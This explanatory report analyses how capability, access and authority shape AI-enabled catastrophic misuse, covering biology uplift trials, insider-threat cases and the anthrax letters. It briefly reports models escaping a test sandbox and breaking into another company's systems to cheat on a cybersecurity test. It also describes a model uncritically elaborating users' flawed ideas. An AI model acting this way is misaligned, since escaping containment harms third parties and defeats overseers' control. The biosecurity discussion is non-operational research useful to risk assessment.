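# Capability, Access and Authority in AI-Enabled Catastrophic Misuse

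## What catastrophic misuse means and how a threat is assessed

Catastrophic misuse of AI is the deliberate use of AI systems by people to help cause mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale. Governments and AI developers try to anticipate it with threat models, which are explicit accounts of who might cause a harm, by what general route, and what obstacles they face. A threat model depends heavily on the kind of person its author has in mind. Suppose two people want to do great harm, and both can use the same AI model. One is a gifted outsider with a strong scientific education but no sensitive job and no authority over others. The other is an employee of average ability who has access to something dangerous at work. A government has to judge which of them is the greater threat.

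The outsider understands a great deal but has very little access, while the employee has the access but understands very little. AI complicates the comparison because it can supply some of what each person lacks. It can explain things to the employee that only the outsider used to know. It cannot simply give the outsider the employee's access, although people disagree about how far a clever person with a good model could get towards obtaining it.

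### Misuse, accident and misalignment

Intent distinguishes misuse from accident. An operator who causes a chemical release by misreading an AI's advice has had an accident, even if many people die. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats misuse and accident as the usual categories when analysts sort AI risks by intent. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from NIST, the US standards agency, covers deliberate misuse and excludes accidental harm.

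Misalignment is a different problem, in which an AI system pursues aims that its designers or users did not want. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that fixing misalignment can make misuse more likely in hypothetical future AI that outperforms people at virtually all intellectual work. A system that reliably does what its user wants will also do so for a malicious user, who could not count on a misaligned system to carry out a plan. The paper concludes that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though in principle some approaches need not. A reader who doubts the size of this effect can still accept that an obedient AI does not protect against a user with bad intentions.

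An incident from July 2026 is close to the boundary of misuse. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. People had set the models a task, but by OpenAI's account the models broke in to cheat on the test, so the case falls outside misuse. It would have been misuse if a person had deliberately directed the models to attack Hugging Face, though the damage could have been the same.

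### How large is "catastrophic"?

There is no agreed threshold for how much harm counts as catastrophic. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, sets one in law. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes the bill as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It applies to risks to which a "frontier model" would materially contribute, meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

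Under the statute, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The ordinary sense of misuse covers help with a weapon but not a model's escape from control. An unsupervised cyberattack could be misuse or misalignment, depending on whether someone ran the model for that purpose.

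Chin sets a far higher threshold of widespread and significant harm, "such as several million fatalities" or severe disruption of the global order. That death toll is tens of thousands of times the Californian number. The choice of threshold affects how much evidence is available and who counts as a plausible threat actor, since many more people could injure fifty others than could kill several million. *Danger Zone*, a review of terrorism risk assessment from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports that the severity of terrorist attacks follows a heavy-tailed distribution, in which small events are common and very large ones rare. Analysts can therefore study a fair number of real attacks near the Californian threshold but none near Chin's, and patterns found among attacks that killed dozens may not hold at that scale.

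### Intent, capability and opportunity

The oldest scheme for assessing a threat has two parts: what an adversary wants and what it can do. *Intelligence Agencies' Threat Assesment on Terrorism-Based Threats* traces this model to a writer named Singer and calls it intelligence agencies' traditional approach, but argues that it falls short for terrorist groups. British counter-terrorism planners still use it under the College of Policing's *Threat, vulnerability and risk* (2026), judging the probability of an attack from the "intentions and capabilities" of hostile groups.

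Threat assessments often add opportunity to intent and capability. GICHD's *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide*, written for teams that clear improvised bombs, calls the three a "threat triad". Opportunity matters because a person may want to do harm and know how, yet never get near a target.

Threat is in turn one part of risk. DHS (2010), the US Department of Homeland Security, gives working definitions in its risk lexicon. For a deliberate attack, threat is the likelihood that an adversary attempts it, taking intent and capability into account. Vulnerability is the likelihood that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the effect if it does. In the simplest version an analyst multiplies them:

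Risk = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt) × consequence

As an invented example, suppose an attack has a 1 in 100 chance of occurring in a given year, has a 1 in 10 chance of succeeding, and would kill 1,000 people if it did. The expected loss is one life a year. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) judged this three-part breakdown a "philosophically suitable framework". This judgment applies to the categories, not to any particular numbers used in them.

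The numbers are the weak point. *Danger Zone* notes that the probability of an attack is often an analyst's best guess, or the output of a more complex formula with its own hidden assumptions. Attackers also respond to defences, which DHS calls threat shifting. When a defender protects one building, the adversary may choose the one next door. A measure that lowers vulnerability in one place can therefore raise the threat in another, and an analyst who estimates each term separately will miss this effect.

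A locked door makes a facility less vulnerable to the outsider but not to the employee with the keys, so vulnerability depends partly on who is attacking. Having the keys could equally count as capability, which DHS defines broadly as "means to accomplish a mission, function, or objective", or as opportunity. Analysts who agree on every fact about the employee may still disagree about whether to classify the decisive one, having the keys, as vulnerability, capability or opportunity. This is a good reason to name it separately.

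### The two things inside "opportunity"

Nuclear security has a more precise vocabulary because the people who guard nuclear plants have long worried about their own staff. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) 2020 guide *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* lists access, authority and knowledge as the attributes that give an insider an advantage. An insider, broadly, is someone whose role gives them trusted access to a protected place, material or system. IAEA (2008), describing an earlier edition, said that access rights together with authority and knowledge give insiders "far greater opportunity than any outsider".

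If knowledge is counted as part of capability, opportunity still includes both access and authority, and a person can have much of one and little of the other. The IAEA guide gives the example of a headquarters manager who has limited physical access to a facility but can issue orders that affect it. A night cleaner in the same organisation might have wide physical access but little authority. Both have opportunity in the triad's sense, but a better lock would hinder only the cleaner, and requiring staff to confirm unusual orders would hinder only the manager.

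This gives three factors besides intent:

- **Capability** is what an actor can do. It covers knowledge, practical skill, planning and organisation, including whatever AI adds to them.
- **Access** is what an actor can reach and use, lawfully or not: materials, equipment, facilities, networks, or AI models themselves.
- **Authority** is a recognised power to direct people, institutions or systems, so that others act on the actor's orders.

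Capability, access and authority can belong to different people. Suppose a bank has an old safe. A locksmith across town has the capability to open it but no access to the building. The cleaner has access to the safe every evening but does not have the skill to open it. The branch manager may know nothing about locks but has the authority to have a clerk open it.

Williams (2009), in *Terrorist Threat Analysis*, proposed that threat is the product of capability, intent and "authority to engage a specific target by a particular attack mode". He ties this authority to an adversary's culture and constituencies, so he seems to mean permission. For example, a group's supporters or religious guides might accept one kind of attack and condemn another. This differs from authority in the sense of command, which is about whether other people obey.

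### Uplift and marginal risk

CSIS compares the effect of AI to adding rungs to a ladder. A harmful outcome becomes feasible once an actor can climb high enough, and each actor starts with some rungs, such as expertise, money, materials, access, personnel or authority. AI can add rungs by supplying information, writing code, making plans or finding out why something failed, but it cannot supply fissile material or the authority of a state. How much a model helps an actor therefore depends on which rungs were missing.

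Uplift is how much better an actor performs with AI than without it. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing similar people who attempt the same task with and without a model. CSIS recommends estimating it separately for novices, experts, organisations and states, because a model may help one group a lot and another only a little. Uplift also depends on the task. CSIS cites one study in which a model helped non-experts write better laboratory protocols, and a trial in which AI made no significant difference to completing the laboratory work.

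Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what is already possible with existing tools. It depends partly on uplift, but the two can differ widely in size. A model might turn a poor chemistry student into a good one and add almost no risk, because the student still has no materials. A much smaller improvement could add a lot of risk if the user lacked only the answer to one question. NIST notes that misuse risks "are not a function of the model alone" and that existing barriers, such as controls on physical materials, may affect real-world risk more than the model does.

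Any estimate of marginal risk needs a baseline, and official documents use different ones. NIST tells developers to compare a new model with the tools threat actors already have, including existing AI models. California's SB 53 excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model". Suppose ten models on the market would all give the same dangerous answer, and no book or website does. An eleventh model that gives this answer adds little risk by NIST's method, but its developer could not use the other ten to claim SB 53's exclusion. NIST's baseline measures the effect of one release more accurately, but it can make each release in a series look harmless while the total risk climbs.

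### Open-weight and hosted models

"AI is available to both" can mean access to a hosted model or to an open-weight one. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on computers it controls, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can refuse a request, watch for suspicious patterns, close an account or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run the model elsewhere.

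In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a post from the research organisation GovAI, Anderljung and Hazell argue that open release makes it harder to stop users from removing safeguards or restoring capabilities that the developer took out. No one can undo the release if severe harm follows. They suggest that developers should sometimes limit high-risk systems to "structured access", which lets people use a model on controlled terms. They acknowledge that restrictions at this early stage almost always hinder some beneficial uses.

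If a hosted model's weights are stolen or leaked, others can run it without going through the developer. NIST advises developers to consider the threat from insiders, such as employees with access to the weights, and suggests limiting who has access or requiring two parties to approve it.

### Two meanings of "greater threat"

The question of whether the outsider or the employee is the greater threat can be about individuals or populations. For individuals, the question is whether a gifted outsider or an ordinary insider, both intent on causing mass harm, is more likely to succeed, and how bad the result would be. For populations, it is whether all capable outsiders together contribute more risk than all insiders.

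The answers can differ because the total depends on how many such people exist, how many of them want to cause harm, and how dangerous each one is. NIST asks developers to estimate the number of malicious actors for this reason. Research on terrorist groups shows a similar difference between harm per attack and total harm. *Danger Zone* cites a study of nearly 400 groups active between 1968 and 2008, which found that a group's size and experience were unrelated to the severity of its individual attacks. Larger and more experienced groups killed more people because they attacked more often.

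AI could shift the comparison of individuals and the comparison of populations in different directions. If a model makes an insider more competent, that insider becomes more dangerous, but the number of people with access stays the same. If it gives expert-level help to anyone who asks, each outsider may remain unlikely to succeed while the number who could make a serious attempt grows. A plant manager deciding how closely to supervise one employee needs to compare individuals, while an AI developer deciding whether to release a model to millions of strangers needs to compare populations. Much of the argument over whether access and authority matter more than intelligence depends on which comparison is meant, so two people who agree on the facts can reach opposite conclusions.

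## Capability: what an actor knows and can do

The gifted outsider's advantage over the employee is capability, which has several parts. Anyone attempting a difficult technical project needs knowledge such as facts and published methods, as well as tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and struggle to put into writing. They also need to plan, which includes judging which approach is likely to work and what to do after a failure. A group also needs organisation, so that its members' separate efforts add up to a result.

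AI supplies some of these parts much better than others. Most of the evidence comes from uplift trials in biology, some done on paper and others in laboratories using only harmless material.

### What AI supplies most readily

Knowledge is the easiest part of capability to acquire. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Anthropic later tested its model Claude Mythos 5 on the same kind of virology questions. The model scored 0.56, compared with an expert average of 0.221, according to its 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks). Such tests are becoming less useful. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology test questions no longer help distinguish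 a new model's abilities from an older one's, although models are still improving on the hardest questions.

More than a dozen specialists tested an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, for Anthropic's 2026 system card. They reported that it could compress weeks of reading across several fields into a single session. The median specialist rated its help at 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 meant it saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4.

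The same specialists thought less of its judgement. The model tended to favour complicated approaches over simple ones that were more likely to work, and it stated guesses as confidently as established facts. When a user proposed a flawed idea, it often elaborated on the idea without challenging it.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) measured one kind of judgement more directly. It gave AI agents the records available at the time of 20 real decisions in drug-discovery and genomics laboratories, and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two agents, running on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next step unaided, even though a one-sentence hint was enough to show that they had the relevant knowledge. The criteria came from what each laboratory had decided, so an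 agent could lose marks for a sensible alternative. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes a related weakness in older tests. These often used images and charts that scientists had selected for publication, whereas daily laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous results.

Tacit knowledge is harder to classify, because people use the term for very different things. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 article by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes three types. Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down but usually has not. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as a surgeon's steady hand. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a team whose members have learned to work together. A model trained on enough expert writing might supply much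 of the weak kind. It can describe a hand movement, but the user still has to practise it.

Researchers have the least data on organisation. Trial participants have mostly worked alone or in teams of two or three, so the results are a poor guide to how AI would affect a large group with a division of labour.

### A test score is not a finished task

Intelligence makes capability easier to acquire, but the two are different. A brilliant physicist who has never held a scalpel is not a capable surgeon. Similarly, a model can outscore most experts on an exam and still leave its user unable to complete the task. Two trials from February 2026 show how large the gap was between mid-2025 models' exam scores and what their users could do.

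*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied how people did on computer-based biology problems with and without large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each usually did one long task, either with or without AI. Everyone could search the internet. There were eight sets of problems, and participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved ones.

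With AI, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On four of the eight sets, the researchers also had scores from experts who had worked without AI, with 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The novices with AI beat the experts on three of those four sets. This comparison doesn't show how well an expert would do with the same models.

A multiple also doesn't show how low the starting point was. *Novice Uplift?*, a sceptical blog post, puts accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it. Those figures give a ratio of 3.4, so the published 4.16 presumably reflects a statistical adjustment. If the post's figures are right, the novices improved a great deal but still got most answers wrong.

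Zhang's team also found that models working alone often outperformed novices using them. The novices evidently did not get the full benefit of the models, perhaps because they asked poor questions or overruled good answers.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial of novices working in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so that refusals would not be an obstacle.

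Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus. The virus they were to produce was harmless. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them written procedures. They had to work out which materials they needed from a long inventory, and could try each task as often as they liked. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

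Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished all three core tasks in the workflow, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with strong records at prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The forecasts reported with the trial were 27% completion with AI and 12% without it. The forecasters had overestimated both how well novices would do unaided and how much AI would help them.

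This result is weaker evidence against uplift than it looks, because with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core tasks. Other measures suggested a modest benefit from AI. In cell culture, which involves growing living cells and keeping them healthy, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

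After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, takes the main result as some reassurance that there was no large effect in its post *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* That seems fair for these models and these users.

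The researchers also tested participants' nonverbal reasoning, which is close to raw intelligence. In the group without AI, people with higher scores were more likely to succeed at cell culture, though they still had to learn how to keep cells alive. The association was almost as strong in the group with AI, but statistically less certain. There was no sign that AI helped high scorers more or less than others.

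The trial isolates capability unusually well because every participant had the same access to an equipped laboratory and the necessary materials. A real outsider would have to obtain all of this and then combine the separate tasks into one project, which nobody in the trial had to do. In other respects a real outsider might have it easier, because the participants could not study between sessions or ask anyone for advice, and they had to stop after eight weeks.

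*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) was an earlier, smaller study. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States recruited ten employees with no hands-on laboratory experience to attempt a standard exercise with laboratory bacteria. Some had an AI reasoning model and others had only the internet. The results slightly favoured AI, but with ten people only an enormous difference could have been statistically significant. The pilot was mainly useful for showing how to run such a study.

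### Missing skill or bad advice?

AI may have helped the novices in Hong's trial so little for one of two reasons. The novices may have known what to do but lacked the manual skill to do it, in which case a better model would not help much. Or the models' instructions may have been wrong, a problem developers can fix.

Some evidence suggests that a lack of laboratory skill held participants back. Those with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and laboratory technique is easier to learn from video than from text. Participants who used AI more heavily did no better at cell culture. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

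Bad advice also mattered a lot. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, an American research organisation, published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on a task in which participants had to choose components on a computer before assembling them by hand, the only task where the AI group had fallen behind at the final step.

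In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people with AI requested materials for this task, and 56 of those requested the correct ones. Only 12 succeeded, so it looked as though the other 44 had made the right choice and then failed at the lab work.

The notebooks, however, showed that many participants had requested several components, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 people used a wrong combination, and four more used the right components but the wrong method. The other 29 used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded, about twice the rate that the original coding implied.

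Rodriguez's team gives 41% as an upper figure for success in the hands-on part. The 29 participants who chose correctly may have been generally more careful, so the others might still have failed with the right components. As a rough guide, if all 60 who requested materials had used a workable approach and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished this task instead of 12. That would be a large gain on one task, but a participant also had to finish two others to complete the core workflow.

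The 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues tested no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. They also cope better with badly written questions, which could matter as much as the extra knowledge because novices write bad questions. The mid-2025 result therefore describes the models and users in that trial, and is a poor estimate of what a current model would do. The uplift may still not be large, because novices who get correct advice could get stuck on something else, and only another laboratory trial can show how many would. SecureBio and RAND expect that future trials with newer models could find more uplift. Hong and colleagues had also warned against treating their estimate as a worst case.

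Jia and colleagues think people rely too much on a lack of laboratory skill to prevent misuse. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a long procedure and recognise common problems takes, they think, weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, which hundreds of thousands of people already have through school, work or a hobby.

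Hong's trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the novices without AI learned to culture cells within eight weeks, a much higher share than the researchers had expected for a task reputed to need a mentor. This supports the view that people can pick up basic skills quickly. Yet about 93% of the same group failed to complete the core workflow, which requires using several skills in sequence. Someone who agrees with Jia about how long each skill takes to learn can still doubt that a beginner will get all of them right in one project.

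### Trained biologists with newer models

The most recent trials have tested people with more training, mostly on written plans. Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs, none of whom had a background in weapons or defence, to write a complete laboratory plan for recovering a difficult virus. They had up to 16 hours of working time. Six had only the internet, and 12 had a version of Claude Mythos Preview without its safeguards. Experts wrote the grading criteria, which covered 96 points and included 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

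Biologists who used the model wrote plans that earned 0.64 of the available points on average, against 0.37 for the internet-only group. But their plans still contained an average of 4.3 critical errors, and even the best had two, so none would have worked as written. A plan with half as many errors may score far higher and still be unusable, so a better score does not necessarily mean that someone can complete the task. Anthropic adds that even a perfect plan would be hard to carry out.

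The company also had the model write five plans by itself, which averaged 4.0 critical errors, slightly fewer than the plans the PhD biologists wrote with its help. Five plans are too few to show whether the model does better alone, but the pattern resembles the one Zhang and colleagues found among novices. On written tasks, the person may add little to what the model can do by itself.

A later exercise suggests that AI can substitute for narrow specialisation. For the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic asked six pairs to devise strategies for protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each pair consisted of a biologist with a PhD and an expert in using language models. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs produced better and more feasible strategies than all three specialist pairs.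 Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the pairs did it in 16 hours.

Anthropic concludes that the model "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge". The exercise had only six pairs, so one unusually good team could have changed the result. Everyone involved had either a doctorate in biology or expertise in using models, so the result concerns the gap between a trained biologist and a specialist. A novice starts with much less knowledge. In another exercise in the same system card, five teams of three people without the relevant expertise tried to plan a catastrophic scenario. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages and the least uplift in acquiring and producing material. Reviewers found critical gaps in every plan.

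Anthropic was testing its own products in all of these exercises, and it has commercial reasons to find its models useful but not dangerous. The exercises also had few participants. Still, the company published mixed results, and one would not expect an exercise meant to impress customers to find that every plan failed.

### Whose uplift matters more?

Researchers disagree about whether to worry more about novices becoming competent or about competent people becoming better. Those who worry more about novices start from how many of them there are. Zhang's team argues that AI is enlarging the pool of people with enough rare knowledge to attempt misuse. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) goes further, arguing that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. Hong's later trial makes that claim hard to accept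 for ordinary novices using mid-2025 models, but it is weaker evidence against the claim for users who already have some training.

The argument for watching trained people is that they are closer to success. They can tell when a model is wrong, and they need help with fewer steps. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. Anthropic's reviewers saw something similar in chemistry, where Claude Mythos 5 gave more help to users who knew more, although non-experts also did better with it than without it.

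Hong and colleagues, however, found no sign that prior biology experience changed how much AI helped with cell culture, though their participants were all relative beginners. One of the specialists who tested Claude Mythos Preview cautioned that the model may seem most helpful in unfamiliar fields partly because users cannot spot its errors there. Novices' own reports of uplift should therefore be treated with more suspicion than experts' reports.

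The dispute also depends on how many trained and untrained people want to cause a catastrophe and how likely they are to succeed, which nobody knows. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 untrained people want to cause one and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, while ten trained people want the same and each has a 1 in 100 chance. Each group contributes an expected 0.1 catastrophes. If AI doubles everyone's chances, it adds the same amount of risk through each group. If it quadruples the untrained people's chances and only doubles the trained people's, it adds three times as much risk through the untrained group. A higher guess for the number of trained people with such intentions could reverse that result, and uplift trials don't measure intentions.

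The trials also don't include the most informative comparison, which is how trained biologists perform in a laboratory with and without a current model. Hong's team and the Los Alamos researchers had novices do laboratory work, while Anthropic asked PhD biologists for written plans. A trained biologist is closer to success than anyone in Hong's trial, so even a small uplift could matter.

### Aum Shinrikyo

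Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. It had much of what the novices in these trials lacked, including years to work and members with graduate training in science. It also had plenty of money and its own facilities. Richard Danzig, Marc Sageman and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a report on these efforts for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

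Aum's biological programme, led by a former graduate student in virology, failed. The group attempted several biological attacks, but none caused any known deaths. Its chemical programme, led by a trained organic chemist, produced the nerve agent sarin. Aum's attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about 20 people and injured thousands. The Tokyo attack would probably count as catastrophic under California's law, but it fell far short of Chin's threshold and the group's own ambitions.

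Aum's money and its members' scientific degrees were evidently not enough for its biological programme to succeed. Danzig and his colleagues judged that chemical weapons had been more accessible to Aum than biological ones, and thought tacit knowledge was part of the reason. They also blamed the group's hierarchy, which let its leader, Shoko Asahara, start and fund a programme without having to persuade anyone, but distorted how members developed the weapons and assessed their progress. The binding constraint on the biological programme was capability, specifically practical know-how, judgement and organisation.

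A current AI model might have changed this by explaining some of the group's errors to scientists who had nobody else to ask, and fear of Asahara, the group's leader, would not have affected its answers. But Aum's trouble was partly that people built on bad ideas without challenging them, and in 2026 Anthropic's graders found Claude Mythos Preview doing the same with unworkable proposals. A better model may well point out such flaws, but someone in the group would still have to take the objection to Asahara and persuade him to change his mind.

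## Access: materials, facilities, networks and AI models

Hong and colleagues gave every novice in their trial a laboratory and materials. An outsider would have to obtain both, and could fail to do so however good a model's advice was. Access means being able to reach something and use it. A visitor on a factory tour can stand beside the controls without being able to operate them. Access can also be remote, as when someone uses a stolen password to open a company's files without going near the building.

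Access also comes in degrees. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, describe Sharif Mobley, an American who did maintenance work and carried supplies at five US nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008. He could move around the plants unescorted, except in their vital areas. Yemeni authorities arrested him in 2010 for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. The phrase "access to nuclear plants" would describe both Mobley and a reactor operator, so a threat model has to specify what a person can reach and what they could do with it.

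### Physical access, digital access and access to models

Physical access covers materials, equipment and buildings. Someone usually has to be in a particular place to use it, so guards and locks can limit it. Digital access covers networks, accounts, data and the computers that control machinery. A person can use it from another country, share it, or keep it after leaving a job if nobody cancels the account.

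Access to an AI model differs from other digital access because it mainly raises the user's capability. An employee who logs in to a hospital's network can alter its records, while one who logs in to a chatbot gets an explanation or a plan that they still have to carry out. This difference shrinks when the model can browse the web, send messages or run programs, because the user can then act through whatever the model can reach.

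Physical access can raise capability too. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, criticise policy debates about bioterrorism for focusing on access to biological materials and digital information and overlooking the tacit knowledge that scientists gain by working in teams within institutions. They cite studies of iGEM, an annual competition in which undergraduates build biological systems with considerable guidance from senior academics. One student who had hoped to learn laboratory work gave up after a few weeks because the project was too short to learn the basics and then apply them.

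A laboratory job gives a person access to materials and, over time, the skill to handle them. The article is from 2014, before language models could explain much biology. A current model could probably supply some of the expert judgement that colleagues used to pass on, but it can't supply years of supervised practice.

### Lawful, stolen and bought access

An insider has lawful access, which comes with a job or a role. Everyone else has to steal access or buy it.

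Stolen access includes breaking in, using someone else's password, hacking, and forcing an insider to help. In 2004 thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where two managers had to work together to open the vault. Bunn and Sagan recount that the thieves kidnapped the managers' families to make the men cooperate. Prosecutors later charged one manager as a willing participant, but he was acquitted. Even perfect vetting of both men might not have prevented the theft.

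Breaking in can also take very little skill. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four layers of fencing at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons site in Tennessee. They reached the outer wall of a building that held enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. They set off alarms, but guards had grown used to false alarms and did not check. The protesters never got inside the building and were nowhere near being able to use the uranium.

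People can buy access legally, for example by paying for laboratory equipment or a subscription to an AI model, or illegally, by bribing an employee. Aum Shinrikyo was far richer than most outsiders and used its money to set up its own facilities, where no employer or colleague from outside the group could ask what its scientists were doing.

People with lawful access have three advantages that thieves and buyers mostly lack. One is local knowledge. When Bunn visited a Russian nuclear institute in the mid-2000s, he saw two radiation detectors in the hallway leading to a vault of weapons-grade material. Staff switched off the more sensitive one every Thursday because work in the building next door set it off. Everyone who worked there knew this, but an outsider could not have learned it from a physics textbook or a language model. Such knowledge counts as a capability that people gain through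 access.

Insiders also have more time. An intruder has to finish before the guards respond, but an employee can come back the next day, wait for a better opportunity, or give up without anyone noticing. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Russia while working at the FBI, could even search an internal database for his own name to see whether he was under investigation.

Finally, colleagues rarely suspect an insider. In 1984, Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi received death threats after a crackdown on Sikh separatists, and officials added security staff at her residence. Two of her own bodyguards assassinated her that October. The officer in charge of her security said afterwards that officials had planned for an attack from outside. At the American nuclear plants, Mobley called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and warned some of them to look out if a holy war came. As far as Bunn and Sagan could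 tell, none of his fellow union members reported him.

Insiders are at a disadvantage because investigators can list everyone who had access. A person who hopes to get away with the crime has reason to fear this, but it would not deter someone who expects to die or wants the credit.

### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died. The casualties alone fall short of California's threshold for a catastrophe, but the attack is still the usual example of a scientist misusing dangerous material. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (Oeschger and Jenal, 2018) collected the views of Swiss life scientists, who could point to no other large-scale misuse of research in their field.

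The Justice Department and the FBI closed their investigation of the 2001 anthrax attacks in February 2010. They concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had planned and carried out the attacks alone. Ivins had died in 2008 while the government was preparing to prosecute him, so no court tested the evidence.

Part of the case against Ivins was scientific. Investigators believed that the anthrax in the letters was derived from RMR-1029, a flask of spores that he controlled at the institute. The FBI asked the National Research Council, an American scientific body, to review the scientific work, and the council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

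Genetic tests were consistent with the flask being the source of the anthrax in the letters, but did not prove it. Some of the mutations shared by the anthrax in the letters and the flask might have arisen independently, and the FBI had not rigorously explored that possibility. The FBI's instructions to laboratories for preparing comparison samples were also too imprecise, which weakened the comparisons. KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case* (2011) quotes David Relman, the review committee's vice chair, as calling the evidence "supportive of a link" to the flask but not a definitive demonstration.

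The committee did not review the rest of the investigation and took no view on whether Ivins was guilty, so its criticisms are compatible with his guilt. In a reply published by the Justice Department, the FBI said that the investigation as a whole, not the science alone, had identified him.

The FBI used access to narrow its list of suspects. According to The Register (2010), it cleared an earlier suspect, Steven Hatfill, because he had never had access to the relevant area of Fort Detrick. Ivins did have access, but so did others, so access alone could not show who was guilty. The list also depended on the link between the anthrax and the flask. If the anthrax came from somewhere else, the FBI was looking at the wrong group of people.

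Even then, a laboratory is the most likely source. The committee agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain, which the Army institute had shared with research laboratories around the world. The evidence that someone with laboratory access was involved is therefore stronger than the evidence implicating any particular laboratory or person.

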